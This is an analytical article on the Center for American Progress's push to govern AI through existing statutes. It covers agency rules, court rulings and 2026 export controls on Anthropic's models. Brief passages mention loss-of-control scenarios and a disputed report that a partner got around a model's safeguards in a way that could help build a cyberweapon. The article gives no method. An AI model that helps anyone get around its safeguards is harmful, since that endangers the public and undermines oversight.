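# The Center for American Progress's Strategy for Governing AI Through Existing Law

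## What does the Center for American Progress want done about AI, and why start with existing law?

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a progressive think tank in Washington, D.C., that writes policy proposals and presses the federal government to adopt them. Since 2023, CAP has argued that the president and federal agencies should act on artificial intelligence immediately, using existing authority (powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives them) while Congress works on new law. At first, it focused mainly on near-term harms: discrimination by automated systems, abuse of personal data and lost jobs.

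CAP has close ties to Democratic administrations. Ballotpedia's *Center for American Progress* cites a 2021 Politico headline that called CAP the most influential think tank of the Biden era. InfluenceWatch's *Center for American Progress*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, cites a press count that found the Biden administration hired at least 70 former CAP staff in 2021 and 2022. Adam Conner, who leads CAP's technology work, was previously the first Washington employee of several Silicon Valley companies, according to his CAP staff biography, *Adam Conner*.

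The Center for American Progress (CAP) gets a small part of its money from the technology industry. Its list of 2021 supporters puts Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in the $100,000 to $499,999 band, and Apple and Samsung in the lowest band. Corporations supplied less than 4 percent of the budget that year. Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety work, is not on the list, but 19 donors are anonymous. Grantable's *Center for American Progress*, which compiles tax filings for 2022 to 2025, shows no dedicated AI safety funder among the 25 largest foundation donors. Early in 2025, CAP stopped publishing donors' names, saying the Trump administration might target them. None of this shows that donors shaped CAP's AI agenda, and one of its first requests was for a federal investigation of AI developers' dependence on the big cloud computing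 companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Statutes, rules and orders

CAP's strategy depends on the difference between three kinds of legal instrument. A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature. It can bind private companies, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

An agency rule gets its force from a statute in which Congress gives the agency the power to fill in details. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final rule that binds whoever the statute covers. Courts can throw out a rule that goes beyond the statute, and an agency must usually repeat the whole procedure to repeal a rule.

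An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. It creates no new power over private companies, so a president who wants to use one to regulate them must rely on power granted by an existing law. President Biden did this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defense, to make companies report on their most powerful models, and told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the requirement within 90 days.

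### What CAP asked for in April 2023

CAP's agenda took shape six months before that order, in a report by Conner (2023), *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. ChatGPT had been public for five months. Conner's starting point was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued in October 2022 after a year of consultation. The Blueprint contains five principles for automated systems:

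- Systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects decisions about them.
- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix problems.

The Blueprint was not binding, and Conner wanted Biden to issue an executive order making it binding, at least on federal agencies. Each agency would have 90 days to write a plan for applying the five principles to its own AI, and would carry out the plan by 2024. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint as acting head of the science office, was by then a CAP fellow, and Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* reported that she was also pushing for the order.

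The other requests built on this, including one for a new White House Council on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the administration's work. Agencies and federal contractors would also use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to assess every AI tool they deployed, and summaries would be public. Conner pointed to the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which gives the president power over federal purchasing, as the authority for including contractors.

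Agencies would also publish a list of their existing powers over AI and a plan for using them, and would consider AI whenever they wrote new rules. Conner gave the example of a nursing home that uses AI to set staffing levels. This could breach the letter or the intent of civil rights or consumer protection law, so the responsible agency might need to revise its rules. The council would work with the Labor, Commerce and Treasury departments on a national plan for job losses. Conner also wanted the Commerce Department to study ways of tracking the chips and computing clusters that train large models, and the National Security Council to study options against the most dangerous systems.

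Most of this concerns the government's own conduct. It affects private companies when they sell to the government or belong to an industry that an agency already regulates.

### The argument for starting there

CAP has not published its theory of change (its account of how it expects its actions to lead to the result it wants) as a chain of premises. The steps below are reconstructed mostly from Conner's report, and their order is not his.

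1. Congress has passed very little technology law, so waiting for Congress is risky.
2. The president and the agencies can move faster.
3. Laws already in force apply to AI, so agencies have real powers to use.
4. Early rules can prevent a repeat of social media, when companies regulated themselves and the harms spread.
5. The president should therefore act now, and use the time to prepare legislation.

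Conner wrote that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years. That depends on what counts as significant, since Congress narrowed websites' legal immunity in sex trafficking cases in 2018. But the comprehensive privacy bill that CAP supported had failed in the previous Congress, and the record gave little reason to expect a quick AI law. Axios cited a roundup of generative AI bills as a sign that Congress was readier than people thought, but this seems weak evidence, since most bills fail. Conner also concluded that an AI law would "likely pass only once" and so had to be broad and flexible. He did not discuss whether a presidential order might reduce the pressure on Congress to pass one.

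The claim about speed holds up for instructions to agencies. Biden signed his order six months after Conner's report and set many deadlines of 90 to 270 days. The claim holds less well for rules that bind companies, which still have to go through drafts and comments. Conner also notes that the Trump administration had told agencies in 2020 to identify their statutory powers over AI, and in 2023 Conner was asking Biden to make them do it again. This suggests that issuing an instruction is easier than getting agencies to follow it. Orders are also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025.

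Existing law covers AI in an important but limited sense. Discrimination law still applies to an employer who discriminates with software. Shahi and Conner (2023), in *Priorities for a National AI Strategy*, quoted Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." But these laws mostly apply to how someone uses a system in a particular industry or toward a particular person. Conner conceded that there might be no general authority across the government to regulate AI tools. An agency can use fair lending law when a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, but that law provides little guidance on how a developer should test a general-purpose model before anyone uses it. Starting with existing law is therefore a fairly strong approach to stopping discrimination but a weak one for governing AI as a whole.

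Much of the report's urgency comes from its comparison with social media. In the Center for American Progress' *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*, a press release, Conner warned against "another age of self-regulation." Rules are plausibly easier to write before an industry has settled its habits, but Conner did not test the analogy, and a few months later Shahi and Conner cautioned that older approaches to harmful content on social media do not transfer easily to AI. The argument also has a gap, because self-regulation is a problem of private companies, and an order that makes federal agencies follow the Blueprint leaves a company free to regulate itself unless it sells to the government or another law applies to it. Closing that gap requires either vigorous enforcement or a new statute, and CAP wanted both.

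### CAP also wanted new law

CAP has always wanted the government both to use existing law and to pass new law. When its April report came out, Conner told Axios that CAP would encourage lawmakers to press the administration to use its powers and also to pursue needed legislation.

The Center for American Progress was calling for legislation before it had an AI agenda. In *A Technology Policy Framework for Online Services Regulation*, Simpson and Conner (2021) proposed an optional tier of regulation for infrastructure companies such as web hosts, a general tier for everyone else, and extra oversight for the largest "gatekeeper" companies. They wanted new statutes and rule-making powers, along with renewed use of existing ones. In the full version of the framework, the Center proposed that Congress outlaw some practices by name and set broader principles that an expert body would turn into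 rules. For example, Congress might ban the sale of biometric data, and the expert body could then forbid companies from scraping photos for facial recognition without permission.

Simpson and Conner declined to say who that regulator should be, calling themselves "agnostic" and holding that form should follow function. The framework also suggests that existing law is not always enough. Civil rights violations online were already illegal, but CAP still thought Congress had to spell out the duty, because enforcement had gaps and companies could exploit open legal questions.

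In July 2023, Shahi and Conner (2023) sent the White House science office a fuller list of CAP's AI proposals as a formal comment, and CAP published a revised version in August. Shahi and Conner asked Congress to write two of the Blueprint's principles into law: safe and effective systems, and protection from algorithmic discrimination. The first could be a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The highest-risk uses would need government approval before deployment, and unacceptable uses would be illegal.

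Their agenda for workers also included measures that a president could not order alone, such as a job guarantee, broader unemployment insurance, limits on layoffs and tax credits for AI that complements workers. In June 2024, CAP published a long study of what agencies could do under existing statutes, and it called for legislation there too.

Shahi and Conner also wanted Congress to designate a specialized AI regulator, either a new agency or an existing one with more powers. This regulator would be different from the White House council proposed in the April report. The council would have brought together the president's domestic policy, economic and science advisers with the relevant agencies to coordinate their work and draft bills for Congress. It would have had no power to write rules for companies or punish them.

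### How much of it Biden ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It addresses many of the same issues as CAP's April requests, though often in a weaker form.

| CAP's request | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Make the Blueprint binding on agencies | The budget office was to set minimum practices, partly derived from the Blueprint, for government AI that affects rights or safety |
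| Create a White House council on AI | A White House AI Council to coordinate agencies, with the deputy chief of staff for policy as chair |
| Assess all agency and contractor tools under the NIST framework and publish summaries | Minimum practices that drew on the framework, and a process to bring AI contracts into line; no universal assessment |
| Have every agency publish its powers over AI and a plan to use them | Specific tasks for named agencies; no general published list |
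| Analyze AI's place in every new regulation | No such requirement |
| Prepare a national plan for job losses | Studies of AI's effects on work and of support for displaced workers |
| Have the White House Competition Council look into the AI market | Agencies were to promote competition, with encouragement for the FTC to consider using its powers |
| Study ways to track AI hardware and models | Mandatory reports on very large models and computing clusters |

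Conner had asked only for a study on tracking, but Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and on clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. These thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own.

The part of Biden's executive order that matters most for CAP's strategy is also the least binding. The order's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress made partly independent of the president. These include the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, two of the main enforcers of the consumer and lending laws that CAP wanted applied to AI. Biden encouraged these agencies to act in several places in the order, but he did not require them to.

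The order overlaps with CAP's report, and the personal ties are real, but neither shows that the report influenced the order. The order cites the Blueprint and the NIST framework, both government documents, and does not mention CAP. CAP was early and well connected, but others were asking for the same things. Shahi and Conner counted more than 63 civil rights organizations that supported making the Blueprint binding, and the government's own AI advisory committee had recommended that agencies use the NIST framework.

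## How would existing laws be applied to AI?

By 2024, hardly anyone in Washington disputed that existing law applied to AI, but few people had worked out which section of which statute an agency could use, and for what. The Center for American Progress (CAP) tried to do this in a June 2024 report with Governing for Impact (GFI), a group that designs regulatory policy. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* makes more than 80 recommendations in five chapters, covering the White House, the Labor and Education departments, housing regulators and financial regulators.

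The Center for American Progress starts with a harm, such as a screening program rejecting a tenant over a years-old eviction notice. It then looks for a statute that covers the harm and an agency with power under that statute, and proposes a step the agency could take, usually a new rule or new guidance.

The Center for American Progress acknowledged that it covered only a sample of agencies. It wrote no chapter on the FTC or the Commerce Department, which were already using their powers on AI. It offered its proposals as options for discussion and warned that some "may not be worth pursuing." It also did not analyze the risk that courts would strike the proposals down, though it expected the Supreme Court to limit Chevron deference (courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute). The Court ended Chevron deference later that month.

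CAP was less careful when it promoted the report. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) called the proposals "substantial and immediately actionable," which is hard to reconcile with the report's warning that every proposal needed more vetting before an agency acted. They also conceded that the proposals would not be sufficient by themselves.

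### A rule for federal contractors

*The White House*, a chapter by Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, proposes a binding rule on how federal contractors use AI to manage their workers. This is one of the strategy's most fully argued proposals. Contractors employ about one in five US workers, so a single rule could cover a large part of the economy without a vote in Congress.

Two earlier measures did not address contractors' use of software to set quotas or track how long their workers spend on each task. In March 2024, the White House budget office issued the minimum practices that Biden had ordered for "rights-impacting AI" (government uses of AI that affect people's rights), including testing and human review, but these covered only agencies' own AI. The Labor Department then published guidance for contractors that use AI in hiring, but it was not binding.

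The legal basis is the 1949 purchasing law that Conner had cited in 2023, the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act. It lets the president set policies that he "considers necessary" to carry out the act, whose goals include "economy and efficiency" in federal purchasing. Under that power, the council that writes the government's purchasing rules could require contractors to:

- test automated management systems before using them, and monitor them afterwards
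- tell employees when AI tools affect them
- guard against discrimination, and adjust the tools for workers with disabilities
- follow requirements on quotas and the pace of work
- protect employees' privacy.

The president would have to explain how this makes purchasing cheaper or more efficient. Shaw and colleagues argue that biased tools increase staff turnover and legal costs, while constant surveillance stresses workers and leads to mistakes. The government then pays for both through its contracts.

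Courts have accepted arguments like this before. In 2009, a federal court in Maryland upheld a rule that made contractors check some workers' immigration status with the government's E-Verify system. President George W. Bush had reasoned that contractors with fewer undocumented workers would be more dependable suppliers. The court required only that his explanation be "reasonable and rational", not that he back it with evidence.

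President Biden had less success. Three federal appeals courts blocked his order that contractors' employees wear masks and get vaccinated against COVID-19. A district court in Texas blocked his $15 minimum wage for contractors in three Southern states, but the Tenth Circuit appeals court upheld the wage rule for seasonal recreation workers in April 2024.

Shaw and colleagues argue that an AI rule would differ from both the vaccine mandate and the minimum wage. The Fifth Circuit objected to the mandate because the 1949 act did not clearly let the president regulate the conduct of contractors' employees, but an AI rule would regulate only the employers. The minimum wage raised contractors' costs immediately, whereas Shaw and colleagues describe the AI rule as quality control that would probably save the government money.

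The first distinction is real, but it does not make the Fifth Circuit's decision "largely irrelevant," as Shaw and colleagues claim. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch decides something of great economic or political importance. A rule that covers a fifth of the workforce could raise the same problem even if it regulates only employers. Shaw and colleagues also do not discuss the reasoning of the other two appeals courts that blocked the mandate.

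The second distinction is weaker. The Center for American Progress doesn't estimate what testing and monitoring would cost or how much the government would save. Its AI rule would also protect "all employees at firms that hold a federal contract," whereas the minimum wage order covered only people who worked on or in connection with such a contract.

The Texas court thought the 1949 act was mainly about buying and selling goods. Testing software that affects work on a government contract fits that view fairly well, but a limit on the pace of work in a warehouse that does no government business is much harder to defend as purchasing policy. In 2024, a narrow rule on testing, disclosure and discrimination probably had a reasonable chance in court. The full version's chances would have depended heavily on which judges heard the case.

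### Housing and lending

Home valuation is one of the easiest areas in which to apply CAP's method. Lenders use automated valuation models to estimate what a home is worth, sometimes instead of a human appraiser. Brookings' *Governing the ascendancy of automated valuation models* reports that these models are sometimes more accurate than appraisers but perform inconsistently in communities of color and low-income neighborhoods.

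Section 1473(q) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires automated home valuation models to meet quality standards and lets agencies add other factors they consider appropriate. Six agencies used this power to propose a rule that would make automated valuations "fair and nondiscriminatory," in the words of the CFPB's *Algorithms, artificial intelligence, fairness in home appraisals*.

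In *Housing Regulators*, Rodriguez (2024) wanted the rule on automated valuation models to cover all mortgage lenders, including the nonbanks that made more than half of home loans in 2022. She also wanted lenders to tell customers when they use these models and let them ask for a different appraisal. Federal agencies later adopted a final rule, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity of Automated Valuation Models*.

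The lending example uses an older and more general law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they reject an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had already told lenders not to use algorithms so complex that the lenders could not give specific and accurate reasons. In *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, Phillips and Conner want the bureau to also require lenders to review their AI systems regularly for discrimination, and to bar them from using credit scores from outside models that nobody can explain.

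Such a rule would bind only lenders, but it would also press developers to make their models explainable if they wanted to sell to lenders. The strength of that pressure would depend on what counts as an explanation. Phillips and Conner want lenders' systems to be explainable to both experts and ordinary people, but they also quote the budget office's view that exact explanations "may not be technically feasible." A strict standard could keep many modern models out of lending, while a loose one might let a lender comply by giving a plausible summary.

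In the same chapter, Phillips and Conner make the much more ambitious suggestion that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, could designate major AI providers and their cloud companies as systemically important "financial market utilities." The Federal Reserve would then supervise them. They argue that the failure of a widely used AI system could spread credit or liquidity problems through the markets.

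This fits the statute poorly. Congress defined these utilities as organizations that run systems for transferring, clearing or settling payments and trades, and all eight that the council had designated were clearinghouses. An AI company could be very important to the markets and still not meet that definition. Phillips and Conner admitted that the idea may look "incongruous" and that AI use had not yet reached a level that would justify it. Klarman and Conner left out both caveats when they listed the idea among the government's existing powers.

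### Powers over the models themselves

The rules for contractors and lenders apply to companies that use AI. Shaw and colleagues also looked for legal powers that could apply directly to AI models and their developers, and found two main candidates in national security law.

One of these laws is the Defense Production Act, which Biden had already used in his 2023 order to require reports on powerful new models. The act lets the president demand reports and inspect the records or property of "any person" to enforce or administer the act itself, or to study whether US industry can support the national defense. It defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that losing them would badly damage security, the economy or public health.

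Shaw and colleagues conclude that the president could demand more information than Biden did. He could ask about models already on the market and about any AI system that seriously threatens, for example, the power grid or the water supply. He could also ask for more than the training details, model weights and safety test results that Biden's order covered.

The text supports much of this. "Any person" includes an AI developer, and nothing in the clause limits it to future models. But the two purposes are narrower than Shaw and colleagues suggest. They treat the first as especially broad, although a demand under it must help carry out another part of the Defense Production Act. The second fits a survey of the AI industry better than an investigation of a single chatbot.

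More importantly, this is only a power to get information. If officials learned that a model was dangerous, they would need another legal power to stop its release.

The other candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block a wide range of international transactions and freeze foreign assets after declaring a national emergency. In August 2023, Biden used it to restrict American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern." That was a natural use of the law, since the threat he described came from abroad.

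Shaw and colleagues suggest that IEEPA might also cover an American company's model that was trained or runs on foreign-made chips. They have in mind "run away or dangerous AI models," so the 2024 report considered loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

The statute gives this theory little support. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. A model may need chips from Taiwan, but the danger comes from what the model can do and how people use it. If foreign parts were enough, almost any American computer product could meet the foreign-source requirement. The chapter also misquotes the test at one point as "unusual *or* extraordinary," which would make it easier to meet.

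IEEPA's main powers concern international transactions, so even if a court accepted the theory, the president could probably block a developer's chip imports more easily than he could order it to shut down a model.

Shaw and colleagues only ask the White House to explore the idea, and they suggest asking the Justice Department for a published opinion on whether emergency responses would be legal. Their main recommendation is that the National Security Council decide in advance what kinds of AI threat count as an emergency and which powers the president could use against them. This planning seems useful whether or not the chip theory works.

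### Would agencies use these powers?

Most agencies had not taken even the first step of listing their powers, as the Trump administration requested in 2020. Shaw and colleagues cite a 2022 Stanford count by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, which found that 88 percent of agencies had published no such list. The Department of Health and Human Services was apparently the only one to respond in detail, and its list inspired CAP and GFI's report. Shaw and colleagues repeat Conner's 2023 request for a new instruction to the agencies, but propose no penalty for agencies that ignore it.

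Agencies did better with a later assignment. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 19 of 24 large agencies met the deadline for publishing plans to comply with the budget office's March 2024 memo. The rest followed within several weeks. But these plans covered only the agencies' own use of AI. An agency can probably describe how it will manage its own software more easily than it can extend its regulation of private companies, so this is only weak evidence that CAP's approach would work.

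An agency can also make little use of a power it has. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed technology products in the housing market, including valuation models. Fair lending and consumer protection laws may cover these products, but GAO found that only the Federal Housing Finance Agency had generally focused its oversight on them.

CAP's approach has support from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) argue that using existing powers is the most effective way to promote safe AI, "at least in the near term." Like CAP, they stress speed, since a new AI regulator would take years to fund and staff. Existing agencies also know their industries, and Corrigan and colleagues think it is easier to teach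 aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. CSET did its own analysis, although Corrigan and colleagues thank Conner and GFI's Will Dobbs-Allsopp for feedback.

Corrigan and colleagues tested the idea on commercial aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before it can legally fly, and the agency also licenses pilots. Both powers apply whatever technology is on board, so the FAA probably doesn't need a new statute to regulate AI in aircraft.

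The FAA's existing software checks assume that a system gives repeatable results and that engineers can trace how it meets each requirement, which is often not true of AI. The checks also don't cover the quality of training data. The agency did not seem to employ the experts it would need to fix these problems, and the government had no common standards for testing AI systems.

Corrigan and colleagues expect many other regulators to find that they also have the legal powers they need. But aviation seems an unusually favorable case, because the FAA approves aircraft before anyone uses them, while housing and lending regulators generally do not approve a landlord's or bank's software in advance.

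The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, a shorter article by Corrigan and Daniels, adds that using existing powers became even more practical after Chevron deference ended, because companies might challenge new regulatory processes in court. This argument is not very convincing, because the FAA would still have to rewrite its rules for AI, and companies could challenge those too.

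The biggest gap concerns general-purpose models. Conner conceded in 2023 that the government might have no general authority over AI tools, and Corrigan and colleagues accept that some chatbots "may not fall neatly under the jurisdiction of any particular agency."

Federal purchasing rules affect developers more directly. The Atlantic Council notes that a December 2025 budget office memo set purchasing and transparency requirements for language models that agencies use. A developer that does not sell to the government can avoid these requirements. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a more direct solution, in which an independent body would license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, but Congress would have to pass a law to create that body.

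## What happened when the courts and the presidency changed?

CAP and Governing for Impact released their catalog of existing powers on June 17, 2024, sharing it first with Axios (2024). Eleven days later, the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to defend broad readings of old statutes. The following January, Donald Trump returned to the presidency after promising to repeal Biden's AI order.

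### The end of Chevron deference

Since *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 case about air pollution, courts had reviewed an agency's reading of a statute in two steps. They first checked whether Congress had directly settled the question. If the statute was silent or unclear, they had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if they would have read it differently.

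The Supreme Court ended this practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. An agency now loses if the court finds another reading better, even if the agency's own reading is reasonable.

Agencies kept some protection. Judges can still give weight to an agency's view if it is well reasoned and consistent over time, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has given the agency. Specific agency actions that courts upheld under Chevron also remain lawful.

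The ruling affects some of CAP's proposals much more than others. The rule on automated home valuations is probably the safest, because Congress expressly let agencies add quality factors they consider appropriate. The main threat to the rule for federal contractors was already the major questions doctrine, which Loper Bright left in place. The proposal to supervise AI companies as "financial market utilities" depends on stretching a definition, and agencies can no longer expect courts to defer to their reading of it.

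The Center for American Progress (CAP) wrote in its 2024 report that if Chevron fell, it would be "more important than ever" to base proposals on close analysis of statutes. That approach works well where the text favors the agency, but it can't save a proposal where the text doesn't. Because CAP had not studied litigation risk, officials had little help in telling which of its recommendations would survive in court.

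The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) predicts the largest effects in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. Agencies might lose more cases there, and might respond by reading their statutes more narrowly. Narrower readings could matter more for CAP's strategy than court losses, because a cautious agency may never propose an AI rule at all.

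The Center for AI Policy, a group focused on catastrophic risk, published *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024) on the day of the ruling, calling on Congress to act. The Center for American Progress also thought legislation was necessary but did not expect it soon.

Loper Bright also limits presidents who want less regulation, because courts don't defer to an agency's implausibly narrow reading of a civil rights law. But courts rarely force an agency to enforce a law, so the ruling restrains an agency much less when it declines to act than when it acts.

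### What the Trump administration revoked

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Agencies then withdrew guidance, meaning published statements of how they read a law or plan to enforce it. Guidance isn't binding, so an agency can usually drop it without the drafts and public comments that a rule requires. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on lenders' duty to explain rejections even when they use complex algorithms, a 2023 circular on the same duty, and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion.

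Effective September 17, 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withdrew its 2024 guidance on how fair housing law applies to advertising on digital platforms. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) explains that the department now issues guidance only when it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens.

None of this changed the statutes:

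| Area | Subject of the withdrawn guidance | Law still in force | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Explaining rejections by algorithms | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB, other federal regulators, rejected applicants |
| Hiring | Background dossiers and algorithmic scores | Fair Credit Reporting Act | CFPB, FTC, state officials, workers |
| Housing | Advertising on digital platforms | Fair Housing Act | HUD, the Justice Department, people who suffer discrimination |

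HUD's notice confirms that the department can still enforce the Fair Housing Act and that victims can sue within two years. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the CFPB's withdrawn interpretations in private cases. After Loper Bright, those interpretations would not bind a judge even if the CFPB had kept them, but a judge may still find their arguments about a statute persuasive.

Private lawsuits are a poor replacement for a regulator, though. A rejected borrower often can't tell that an algorithm was responsible, let alone that it was biased, which is why the duty to explain rejections matters. Bias in software often takes the form of "disparate impact," in which a seemingly neutral practice hurts one group more than others, and in April 2025 Trump also told agencies to give such cases low priority.

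The withdrawals confirm part of CAP's argument, since existing law kept applying to AI after the president changed. But most of the quick progress under Biden had come through orders and guidance, which his successor could remove almost as quickly, and this weakens another part of the argument. A final rule, such as the one on home valuations, gives more lasting protection.

### States, waivers and surveillance pricing

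As federal agencies retreated, CAP put more effort into defending state law. In 2024, it had already named state laws as one of the few tools left if Congress did nothing. The threat to these laws was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, with versions lasting five or ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but in a report that November, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, CAP warned against reading the vote as broad support for state laws. CAP thought the moratorium had failed mostly because of bad drafting and the special rules for budget bills, and expected Republicans to try again.

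CAP objected mainly that Cruz's moratorium would have stopped states from restricting AI without creating a federal standard in exchange. Its definition of AI was broad enough to cover almost any computational tool, and private parties could have sued to enforce it. The Senate version also dropped an exemption for criminal laws, so it could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

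CAP also argued that the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The argument is fairly convincing for a state's control over how its own judges use AI. It is much weaker for state laws on private companies, because Congress has wide power to regulate interstate commerce and can displace state laws when it does so.

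The Center for American Progress (CAP) is open to some preemption. It wanted a "federal floor," national minimum protections that states could exceed, and pointed to the Clean Air Act as a model. It also spoke well of federal privacy bills that would have replaced some state laws. CAP conceded that small companies' worries about following many different state laws "may not be baseless," but a federal floor would only partly address them, since states could still add different requirements.

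A few weeks later, Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Democratic senators saw it as an attack on state authority, and Axios reported that Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to deny it federal funds.

CAP also opposed Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The White House science office would run the program and could overrule an agency that rejected a waiver. In a September 2026 CAP report, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner called the bill a "Trojan horse" for deregulation.

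Cruz argues that old rules can block useful AI products without protecting anyone, and that supervised trials would show Congress which rules to change. The argument has some merit. The FAA's software checks, for example, might keep out a safe AI system just because its results aren't repeatable. CAP itself had described Utah's regulatory sandbox favorably in 2025, as a way to allow innovation while monitoring the results.

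Cruz's bill would let companies seek relief from any federal rule that they think holds back AI, and the White House could grant it over the objections of the agency that knows the risks. CAP's strategy relies on existing rules, so a general power to suspend them would undermine most of it. A narrower bill that left the final decision with the agency would keep much of what Cruz wants.

CAP still sought action from federal agencies under Trump. In September 2026, Megan Shahi, Zoë Baird and Jared Bernstein proposed steps the FTC could take against surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. The FTC had proposed a policy statement on the practice. CAP wanted the commission to go beyond disclosure, limit harmful uses of personal data and give people real control over how businesses use their information to set prices.

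This repeats the 2023 approach and faces a familiar legal problem. To ban a practice as unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. A store could reply that it gives some customers lower prices, or that informed shoppers can go elsewhere. The FTC's case is probably strongest where the data shows that a customer is desperate or has no alternative. Because a policy statement is guidance, a later commission could withdraw it.

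### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to particular AI models, a step that CAP's 2024 report had struggled to find a legal basis for.

In April, the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models."

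The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump's order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing and did not invoke a specific statute. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have made the program mandatory without one.

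Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic then disabled both models entirely. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

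The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

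Commerce did not publish its order, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on June 16. The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

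According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two legal provisions:

- a regulation on exports for military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia
- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation is a poor fit because Commerce restricted access for citizens of every foreign country and named no military intelligence use. The second provision is closer to the government's concern. The more basic problem is that a person who uses Fable over the internet may not be receiving an export. The user gets answers, while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

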